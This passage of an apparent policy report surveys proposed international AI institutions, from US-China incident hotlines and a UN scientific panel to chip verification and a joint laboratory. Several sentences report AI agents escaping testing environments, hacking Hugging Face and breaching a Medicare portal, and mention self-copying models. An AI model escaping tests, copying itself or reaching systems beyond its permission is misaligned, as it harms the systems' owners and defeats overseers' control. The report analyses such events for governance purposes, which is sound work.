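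Four cases can't prove much, and they would prove even less if all four were successes. Judging whether shocks help states reach agreements, for example, requires counting failures too. If 8 of 10 successful agreements followed a shock, but so did 32 of 40 failed attempts, the success rate is 20% with or without a shock. Failures also get less attention. Between 1978 and 1989, for instance, the superpowers tried three times to agree on limits for anti-satellite weapons. They gave up partly because a spacecraft that can repair a satellite can also wreck one, and neither side would let inspectors close enough to tell the difference.

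### The conditions applied to AI

There were some alarming AI incidents in 2026, but nothing like Hiroshima. Worries about cyberattacks led the Trump administration to arrange for the government to examine frontier models before release, but Chesterman (2026) points out in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that this scrutiny is voluntary and the testing process is classified. So far, the shock has led to a hotline between Washington and Beijing, but no limit on what anyone may build.

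No government has an estimate for AI comparable to the American figures for CFCs. Whether a limit would be worthwhile depends largely on its cost. If an AI catastrophe would cost the United States $10 trillion, a $50 billion testing rule would be worthwhile if it cut the probability of catastrophe by more than half a percentage point, while a $1 trillion pause would have to cut it by more than ten points. The United States could therefore have a selfish reason to accept inspected testing even if it rejected a pause. The Montreal negotiators also knew that substitutes for CFCs were coming, whereas a government that gives up a more capable AI model has nothing equivalent to use instead.

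Computing power is the best candidate for something to measure. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, conclude that many of the ideal technical tools aren't feasible yet but that physical inspections of data centres can often replace them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) adds that intelligence agencies probably already know where the large data centres are. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares a register of chips to the IAEA's accounts of nuclear material, and monitoring electricity use to environmental sampling.

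Eight kilograms of plutonium will be about as dangerous in 2050 as it is now, but the computing power needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. If it halved every year, a limit on computing power would have to be 32 times lower after five years to have the same effect. A data centre that trains a dangerous model can also look like one that serves ordinary customers, and its computers may hold commercial and military secrets unrelated to the treaty. Even an accurate register of chips would omit smuggled ones, just as the IAEA's accounts omitted Iraq's secret programme.

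Chesterman notes that a few companies in a few countries control the chips, cloud services and models on which frontier AI depends. AI therefore has few suppliers, at least for advanced chips. Open-weight models can have many suppliers because, unlike CFCs or plutonium, they cost almost nothing to copy.

Inducements could help win agreement to limits and inspections, since China wants chips and developing countries want computing power. But the United States has begun to give up its best offer to China by allowing sales of H200 chips without asking for any safety measures in return. Each generation of chips sold on these terms leaves the United States with less to offer in exchange for inspections.

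Penalties for staying out of an international AI agreement would work against most countries, because the United States could cut off their supply of chips. It is much harder to see who could penalise the United States or China. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives some reason for hope, because the prospect of losing exports helped persuade the US Senate to ratify it. Access to the European market might give American AI companies a similar reason to accept common rules, although the US government could respond with tariffs.

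AI comes closest to meeting the conditions on measurement and suppliers, two of the six, but it may meet them less well as computing gets cheaper. Neither leading government has yet decided that a binding limit is in its own interest, which was the condition missing in 1946.

### Does change need a crisis?

Chesterman argues that "major change in the institutions of global order requires crisis." The League of Nations followed the First World War and the UN followed the Second, and he traces the IAEA to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe found in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that radical schemes can win broad support when a technology threatens human survival. But in the years after 1945 that support could be "tenuous and cynical", as Stalin's offer of inspections suggests.

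Other scholars think that institutions created in a crisis are often badly designed. Erik Jones, Daniel Kelemen and Sophie Meunier argued in 2016 that European governments tend to agree to only the minimum needed to end an emergency, and that the gaps they leave help cause the next one. During the euro crisis, for example, governments created a common bank supervisor but no common deposit insurance. Christian Kreuder-Sonnen showed in 2019 that emergency powers taken by international organisations sometimes become permanent, which critics of global governance fear.

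The claim that change needs a crisis is hard to test, because almost any agreement follows some crisis if one looks back far enough. The IAEA opened twelve years after Hiroshima, while the plan drawn up within a year of the bombing failed. A crisis also doesn't guarantee an agreement. COVID-19 killed millions of people, but WHO members still haven't finished their Pandemic Agreement.

Preparation seems to matter at least as much. Governments had signed the ozone convention before scientists reported the loss over Antarctica, so negotiators already had a text to build on and regular meetings. Governments could likewise prepare for AI by agreeing on inspection procedures before a disaster gives one country a reason to refuse them, as China refused the WHO's audits in Wuhan.

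## Proposed international AI institutions and the powers they need

Proposed international AI institutions range from the least demanding, a hotline on which governments warn each other of accidents, to the most demanding, an international laboratory with the sole right to build the most powerful systems. Scientific panels, shared testing, certification of countries, and inspection of chips and data centres fall in between, listed roughly from least to most authority a state would give up.

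### Incident channels

A state that joins an incident channel promises to warn the other members when something goes wrong, but keeps all its other powers. The channel needs a definition of an incident, an office in each state that is staffed around the clock, and some understanding of what recipients will do with a warning.

The United States and China have settled little of this in public. They held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) reported that Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the dialogue and agreed to set up the channel. The White House said the dialogue would meet again by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In mid-November, EconoTimes'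 *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. United Daily News gave its date as 27 November. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but five days later a commentary in the Chinese magazine Caixin, Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the next dialogue as planned for that month, so the summit was apparently not that dialogue.

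Trump and Xi made some looser promises in Shenzhen. Trump said afterwards that they would "do some joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or when anyone would negotiate them. Bessent said the presidents had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks mentioned this. Two years earlier, President Biden and Xi had agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published that promise. The new promise covers far more decisions, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

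A vague threshold would weaken the channel most, because a side that reports only what it considers serious can stay silent about anything embarrassing. The United States and the Soviet Union were more specific in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. An AI equivalent could list events, such as an agent escaping from a test or a model copying itself to outside computers. The channel would also fail if one side didn't answer. In February 2023, after the American air force shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

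Even a good channel between the American and Chinese governments would not help third countries much. Australia would have learned nothing from it about the Medicare breach, because the victim was neither American nor Chinese. Extending the channel to more countries would cost very little, and nobody has raised a strong objection in principle. The obstacle is that a government that admits an accident may face sanctions or ridicule, which also discourages countries from reporting disease outbreaks.

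### Scientific assessment and forums

The UN's scientific panel requires even less of states than a hotline does, because they don't have to share information with it, but it involves all 193 UN members. Its 40 experts review existing research on the risks, benefits and effects of non-military AI. They serve three-year terms, and no more than two may have the same nationality. They give governments a yearly summary that is meant to inform policy but not to recommend any.

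The panel can also publish short briefs between its annual reports. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that a brief released as the General Assembly opened in September 2026 described how OpenAI's agents had broken out of their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face in July. Two months is quick by UN standards. The UN's climate science panel takes five to seven years to complete a full assessment, partly because governments approve its summaries line by line. But governments find it hard to disown sentences they have approved, and they can ignore the AI panel's findings more easily.

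The panel cannot demand records from a company or test a model itself, so it knows only what companies and outside investigators choose to publish. It may still be useful where governments disagree about how dangerous an AI race is, because both sides might believe a finding signed by American and Chinese scientists.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments, companies and researchers discuss such findings, but it has no power to adopt rules. According to the Center on International Cooperation, 128 of the 194 statements in the UN General Assembly's 2026 general debate mentioned AI, up from five in 2022. Those statements included Trump's attack on global rules, so the count measures attention to AI more than support for governing it internationally.

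The Security Council is the third forum, and the only one of the three that could issue binding orders. France, which called the September meeting, argued that AI falls within the Council's remit because it makes expertise in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical weapons easier to get. The United States disagreed with the direction of the discussion, and China prefers the UN's wider membership. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that when a journalist asked whether the dialogue with Washington would be a sufficient framework for governing AI, China's foreign ministry replied that the UN should be the main channel.

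### Shared testing

A network of AI safety institutes launched in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not among them. In late 2025 the network dropped the word "safety" from its name, as the American institute had done a few months earlier.

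In joint exercises, several institutes have run the same tests on the same model and found that small differences in method can change the results. If a model completes a hacking task in 30% of attempts, an institute that allows one attempt will report a 30% success rate. An institute that allows ten attempts and counts any success will report about 97% (1 − 0.7¹⁰), if the attempts are independent. A treaty that applies above a certain level of capability would have no clear meaning until countries agreed on details like this.

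A state gives up very little by joining, because each institute remains under its own government and the results are not binding. The work requires staff, money and access to models before release. The United States allocates about $10 million a year to its institute, roughly an eighth of the British budget, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has offered the British institute's expertise to other countries, as 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* announced. This is a practical way to address the shortage of experts without a treaty.

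Getting access to models is harder. Developers have mostly given institutes access voluntarily, and a company that disliked the results could withdraw it. A national law could compel access only from companies within its reach, so the British institute depends on American companies' goodwill or their interest in the British market. Testing for dangerous capabilities also produces dangerous information. Governments could share test scores but withhold the transcripts, since they are unlikely to tell nine partners, let alone 192, exactly how a model helped a tester plan a biological attack.

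### Certifying countries

In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues, a group that included academics and two Microsoft employees, proposed an International AI Organisation that would certify countries and leave companies to national regulators. It would deal only with civilian AI. The scheme would work in five steps:

1. Member states agree on minimum standards for overseeing AI, for example that a regulator must be able to inspect developers and stop an unsafe release.
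2. Each state writes these standards into its own law and enforces them on its own companies.
3. The organisation examines whether the state has suitable laws and actually enforces them.
4. If so, it certifies the state. If not, it explains what is missing and comes back later.
5. Members ban imports of products that contain AI from uncertified countries, or that companies made with such AI. They may also refuse to sell those countries AI chips.

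The organisation would only publish a judgement about a government. Its officials would not enter companies' offices or give them orders. Other governments would impose the penalty, using their existing right to control their own imports. This makes the proposal easier to reconcile with sovereignty than an international regulator would be.

For example, a country's AI companies might sell $30 billion a year abroad at a 20% profit, or $6 billion. Meeting the standards would cost the country $2 billion a year, so without a penalty it refuses. If certified countries buy 20% of its exports, their ban costs it $1.2 billion in lost profit, and refusing is still cheaper. If they buy half, the ban costs $3 billion, so joining is cheaper. The country breaks even when they buy one third. Each country that joins adds its market to the ban and makes refusal more expensive for the rest, as happened with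 CFCs. Joining is hardest for the early members, who bear the cost of the standards before the penalty is large enough to persuade others.

Certification probably couldn't force the United States to accept rules it opposes, however, though it could spread rules that the United States already supports. Members' hospitals, banks and ministries run on American models, and banning those models might harm the members more than the American companies. In that case the threat of a ban wouldn't be credible. Washington could also retaliate by withholding chips.

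Aviation is the closest existing model. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits the governments that supervise airlines. In 2015 it publicly flagged serious safety concerns about Thailand's regulator, and Japan, South Korea and China stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. Thailand created a new regulator and rechecked its airlines, and the agency removed the flag in 2017. The United States also rates foreign regulators itself. It downgraded Mexico's regulator in May 2021, and Mexican airlines could not open new routes to the United States until it restored the rating in September 2023.

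Rules against money laundering show that the method can work without a treaty. The G7 countries founded the Financial Action Task Force in 1989. It has about 40 members but evaluates more than 200 jurisdictions with the help of regional bodies. It puts countries with serious weaknesses on a "grey list", and banks elsewhere then become more suspicious of customers from those countries. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that listing reduced a country's capital inflows by 7.6% of its GDP on average.

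The task force's record also raises doubts about fairness. In 2016 its assessors gave the United States the lowest possible rating for transparency about who owns companies, yet the United States never appeared on the grey list. Many other countries have passed the laws that the task force wants but hardly use them. An AI certifier would also be tempted to excuse the powerful and to accept good paperwork from everyone else as proof of compliance.

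AI would also be harder to police at the border than aviation. Airport officials can see where a plane is registered, but a customs officer can't tell whether an engineer designed a gearbox with an uncertified model. Importers would have to declare the use of such models, and officials would have to check some of the declarations. Customs couldn't stop open-weight models from crossing the border. The ban would work best on services that companies sell openly, such as paid access to a model.

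No organisation certifies countries for AI in 2026. Companies can obtain a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary international standard for how organisations manage AI, but the certificate doesn't establish that a particular model is safe.

### Checking chips and data centres

Certification relies on governments to monitor their own companies. Rival governments that don't trust each other's regulators would want to verify compliance themselves, and most proposals for doing this start with AI chips.

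A large training run is difficult to hide, although finding out what the chips are doing is harder than detecting them. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip sold from 2022, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in practice, so a run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy 100,000 of them for about 29 days. With cooling, the chips would draw roughly 140 megawatts, as much as 100,000 American homes.

| What to check | How | Main obstacle |
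|---|---|---|
| Who owns the chips | Sales records, serial numbers and spot checks | Smuggled chips and chips from unregistered factories |
| Where a chip is | Timed signals from known locations | The owner can disconnect it or steal its key |
| How big a data centre is | Satellite images and electricity use | Size doesn't reveal purpose |
| What the chips compute | Secure logs that inspectors can test | Chips can't yet keep logs that a determined state couldn't forge |
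| What the finished model can do | Tests before release | The developer may hide the model, or improve it later |

The location check relies on the speed of light. A server in Singapore sends a random number to a chip, which signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the answer arrives after 4 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 800 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 400 kilometres of the server. A cheat can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the answer, but can't make it seem nearer without copying the key. The method could catch many smuggled chips, but it can't detect how they are used.

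In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check how AI chips are used. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model it was training, and the developer would keep a full record of the run. Inspectors would pick some chips at random, repeat short stretches of the training, and see whether the results matched the fingerprints. They wouldn't need to check many chips. If 1% of a country's registered chips took part in a secret run, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). But the inspections couldn't catch a run on unregistered chips, and existing chips don't have the necessary security. Repeating a stretch of training also requires the model and its data, which are the developer's most valuable secrets, so the inspectors would need a sealed facility that both sides trusted.

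False alarms could be a serious problem too. If inspectors examined 1,000 data centres a year and two were breaking the rules, a test that catches 90% of violators and wrongly flags 5% of innocent sites would produce about two correct alarms and 50 false ones. A government couldn't threaten sanctions on that basis. It would need a cheap second check, such as a visit, before anyone made an accusation, and states would have to agree to those visits in advance.

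Developers are also making the measurements harder to interpret. Models now improve substantially through further training on practice tasks, which looks to an outsider much like serving customers. A treaty that counted only initial training would miss a growing share of the total. Companies can also split a training run across several sites, though this is somewhat less efficient.

States object to monitoring mainly because the same tools can be used for spying. In July 2025, after American legislators proposed mandatory location checks on exported chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged tracking and "back door" risks in a chip it sold there. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. The United States would have similar worries about foreign inspectors in data centres that also do military work. Equipment that both sides had designed and examined would address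 part of this objection, but it doesn't exist yet.

Meanwhile, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers on 16 November 2026, and China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rules, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The rules are meant to stop Chinese organisations from renting hardware abroad that they can't buy. To comply, cloud companies will probably have to collect more information about their customers, which a treaty's inspectors would also want. But because the rules are one-sided, they give China no reason to cooperate with them.

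American chips may also be losing value as a bargaining tool. According to TechRadar, Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were building their own chips, although he thought they were probably many years behind. Chips that China makes for itself wouldn't appear in American sales records, so a chip register would need Chinese factories to report their output. Starting the register would be easier before those factories produced millions of chips.

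### A joint laboratory

People who call for a "CERN for AI" mean very different things by it. CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, opened in 1954 with twelve member states. Its members share the cost according to their wealth, publish the results, and remain free to do their own physics research at home.

A laboratory on that model could study how to make AI safe. Lewis Ho and colleagues wrote in 2023 that such a project might draw safety researchers away from the companies where they can influence products, and that companies might not let it study their best models. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, suggested in the same year that democracies fund a network of non-profit laboratories to prepare defences against dangerous AI. He preferred several laboratories to one, partly so that no single group could seize control of the technology.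 Under either version, states would have to provide money and share some secrets but would not have to give up authority over their companies.

A laboratory that built frontier models itself would be far more expensive. CERN costs roughly $1.5 billion a year, and the infrastructure spending Kratsios described for four American companies in 2026 was more than 400 times as much. Countries without frontier companies might pool their money for such a laboratory to avoid depending on the United States or China, but this would add a competitor to the race and could make it more dangerous.

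The most radical version gives the laboratory a monopoly. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed that one multinational consortium develop advanced AI in a highly secure facility, while every member banned such work elsewhere. This closely resembles Baruch's plan for uranium. Inspectors wouldn't have to judge a project's purpose, but the leading country would have to give up its lead. A monopoly would also put all the danger in one place, and anyone who captured the laboratory would face no rival. States would need to agree on who controls it before it succeeds, because afterward the people with access to its systems could win any dispute over control.

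### Binding limits without a laboratory

States could also forbid the most dangerous AI work. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a facility open to inspection.

Sixteen H100s running continuously would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a hidden cluster just below the size limit couldn't break the training limit quickly. But the training limit is very strict. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023, so the treaty would prohibit new runs one twentieth of that size. The treaty's supporters accept this because they think a superintelligent system might kill everyone. A government that thinks the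 risk is much lower would see the treaty as giving up a great deal for a speculative gain.

A milder treaty could require a pause only when tests find a specified capability, such as the ability to carry out AI research without people. Companies could continue until then, so the pause and its economic costs would come only if the danger seemed to be arriving. The treaty would depend completely on the tests, though, and the parties would have little time to act on a result.

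No major government supports either kind of limit. Trump's "joint guardrails" could in principle become such a limit, but he told the Asia-Pacific summit in the same week that superintelligence was "almost completely good". In Congress, the Democratic representative Yassamin Ansari has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, VOA reported. China has said that AI must remain under human control but has not proposed a limit on its own companies.

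### What the 22 leaders asked for

The September appeal, the *Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, doesn't choose one of these institutions. It contains three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment, and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
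- UN members should consider setting up an international body that could write standards, help to verify compliance and call governments together when AI reaches certain levels of capability.

The first two requests amount to shared testing and an incident channel open to more countries. The third could mean almost anything from an office that organises meetings to an inspectorate. The text published by the President of the Republic of Finland does not specify who would set the thresholds, how members would vote, who would pay, or what would happen to a country that refused. Support is likely to divide over these questions. Leaders often leave them open to get more signatures, and an exploratory text can't reasonably settle them.

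The first request, mandatory testing before deployment, needs a law because a company can't require its competitors to test. Such testing also would not prevent accidents during development. The OpenAI agent that entered the Medicare portal was taking part in an internal evaluation, so OpenAI could have complied with this request and still caused the breach.

The first signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya, and ministers from Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Neither the United States nor China signed. Britain, France, Japan, South Korea, India and Brazil had not signed either when Finland published the text, which remains open to other leaders. Only five of the 19 countries in the G20, the group of large economies, were among the first signatories. The signatories' countries have many customers and do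 some important research, but they are home to few of the companies whose conduct the signatories want to change.

### Why companies might want rules

The requests Altman and Amodei made to the Security Council in September would require fairly little authority. Amodei's two requests, common testing standards and international incident reports, would need agreement among national institutes and a place to send the reports. Altman's statement that laboratories in San Francisco should not decide alone does not specify who should decide with them. Amodei went further in a November essay about legislation. According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*, he proposed risk assessments, audits and independent evaluators, as well as measures to manage the pace of frontier development. Managing the pace would require binding limits, which no voluntary institute could impose.

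A company may ask for rules because competition makes it hard to slow down alone. If it does, it loses customers and researchers to a rival, and the world is no safer. A rule for everyone lets it take a precaution it already wanted to take. If this is its reason, the company should want the rule to cover foreign competitors too, and it should be willing to accept costs it can't avoid.

A large AI company may also expect the rule to hurt its competitors more. If compliance costs $50 million a year, a company with sales of $50 billion pays 0.1% of its revenue, while a start-up with sales of $100 million pays 50%. Restrictions on open-weight models would help companies that sell access to closed models. One international standard is also cheaper to follow than 50 national ones, and a company that has met an official standard has a better defence in court after an accident.

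Executives may have several motives, and we can't tell from their public statements which one dominates. The specific rules their company lobbies for are better evidence. In 2023 Time magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act while Altman was calling for global regulation. A cap on the size of training runs would restrict the leading companies most, whereas a licence with heavy paperwork would burden small companies most. A leading company that supports a cap is therefore probably not just protecting its market. Governments can make use of a company's offer without settling the question of motive, for example by accepting independent testing and exempting small developers from the expensive requirements.

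### One central body or many

In 2020 Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp used the history of other international regimes to compare a central AI organisation with separate ones. They saw two clear advantages in a central body. It would have more political weight, and it would save governments the expense of attending many forums, which matters most to small countries that can't staff them all.

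They also saw two clear dangers in a central body. It may be slow and brittle, because a large membership takes years to write rules and more years to change them. It may also have to choose between demanding rules and wide participation, since strict treaties lose reluctant states and those that keep them tend to require little. With several institutions, a small group can adopt strict rules while a larger group continues to talk.

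When several bodies deal with the same subject, states can choose whichever suits them, which could help or hinder international governance. In the 1980s, rich countries dissatisfied with the UN's intellectual property agency moved the subject into trade negotiations, where they could link patents to market access. They got much stronger rules, which many poorer countries still resent. But the same freedom lets states get around a body that one member has blocked. Russia prefers to discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva because it has a veto there, and other governments responded by taking the subject to the General Assembly.

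Cihon and colleagues concluded that a well-designed central body could be beneficial, but that being stuck with a bad one might be worse than having many separate bodies. They expected fragmentation to continue for some time and recommended monitoring whether the separate bodies came to cooperate. Huw Roberts and colleagues revisited the question in 2024 and favoured strengthening the existing weak institutions, because competition between the great powers made a new central one unlikely to work.

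The events of 2026 support that forecast. The Center on International Cooperation describes AI governance as moving at three scales at once, through coalitions of like-minded states, a narrow deal between the United States and China, and the UN's universal bodies. China also has a new organisation in Shanghai. This arrangement wastes effort, and a country could easily receive incompatible definitions of a "serious incident" from four different bodies. But a single body would have needed American and Chinese consent to everything, so the hotline, the testing network and the panel might all still be under negotiation.

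The tasks also require different members. Nearly every country should be able to report an incident, but only a few can test a frontier model, and only those with large data centres need to open them to inspectors. The bodies still need a common technical standard, more than a shared headquarters, so that they use the same definitions and a test result from one can trigger a meeting at another.

### Clubs and universal membership

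A club of willing states can start sooner and demand more than a body with 193 members. It can also keep some benefits for members, such as market access or shared test results, which gives outsiders a reason to join. The American economist William Nordhaus modelled climate clubs in 2015 and found that, without penalties for outsiders, countries formed at best small coalitions that cut emissions very little. Most regions joined once the model included a modest tariff on all goods from outsiders. Country certification applies the same idea to AI.

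Whether a club would make AI safer depends on who is in it. If the signatories of the September appeal formed one, they could protect their own markets and hospitals but would control few frontier developers. A club of the United States, China and the few countries that make chips would cover nearly all frontier developers, but to other countries it would look much like the "gatekeeping" that Pakistan's foreign minister warned about. The members could weaken that impression by publishing the conditions for joining, sharing safe models with outsiders, and giving their evidence to the UN panel.

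The club that is most active at the moment hasn't decided on its members. Burnham has promised to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to reach a global agreement on AI, and presented the country as an "honest broker", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. He wants leaders to sign a "Manchester Compact" at their summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. It would have four parts:

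- people can tell when an AI system is going wrong, and step in;
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- the public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The British AI Security Institute is due to publish proposals for international technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami, where Trump hands over its presidency. These standards may be the most useful part of the plan, since national institutes could adopt them whether or not the leaders sign anything. The four principles are broad enough that most governments could endorse them without changing what they do.

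The plan needs the approval of both the United States and China, according to enikos.gr's summary of a Politico report, *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. One senior figure familiar with the British discussions described the approach as "almost" a coalition of the willing, which is a different strategy. The G20 works by consensus, so a compact for all its members can contain only what Trump and Xi both accept. A coalition could go ahead without them, but the result would no longer be a G20 agreement. British officials apparently mean to begin with private talks and avoid a confrontation in Miami.

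British politicians have in mind the precedent of the London summit of April 2009, when Gordon Brown persuaded the G20 to strengthen financial regulation after the banking crisis. The leaders created the Financial Stability Board, which is not based on a treaty and can't bind its members. It coordinates standards, and countries review one another's compliance. Much stricter rules on bank capital followed in 2010, although national governments took many years to put them into law and some softened them. An AI body with similar powers would be well within what states normally accept. But in 2009 the financial crisis had already hurt economies around the world, and the American government wanted a deal.

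Britain has also chosen to seek international agreement before introducing its own AI legislation, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A British law might drive away investment and would have to change if a global standard followed. But waiting lets any reluctant member of the G20 delay British law as well as the compact, and it leaves Britain asking other countries for rules that it hasn't adopted. By contrast, the United States had banned most CFC sprays nine years before it asked other countries to do more in Montreal.
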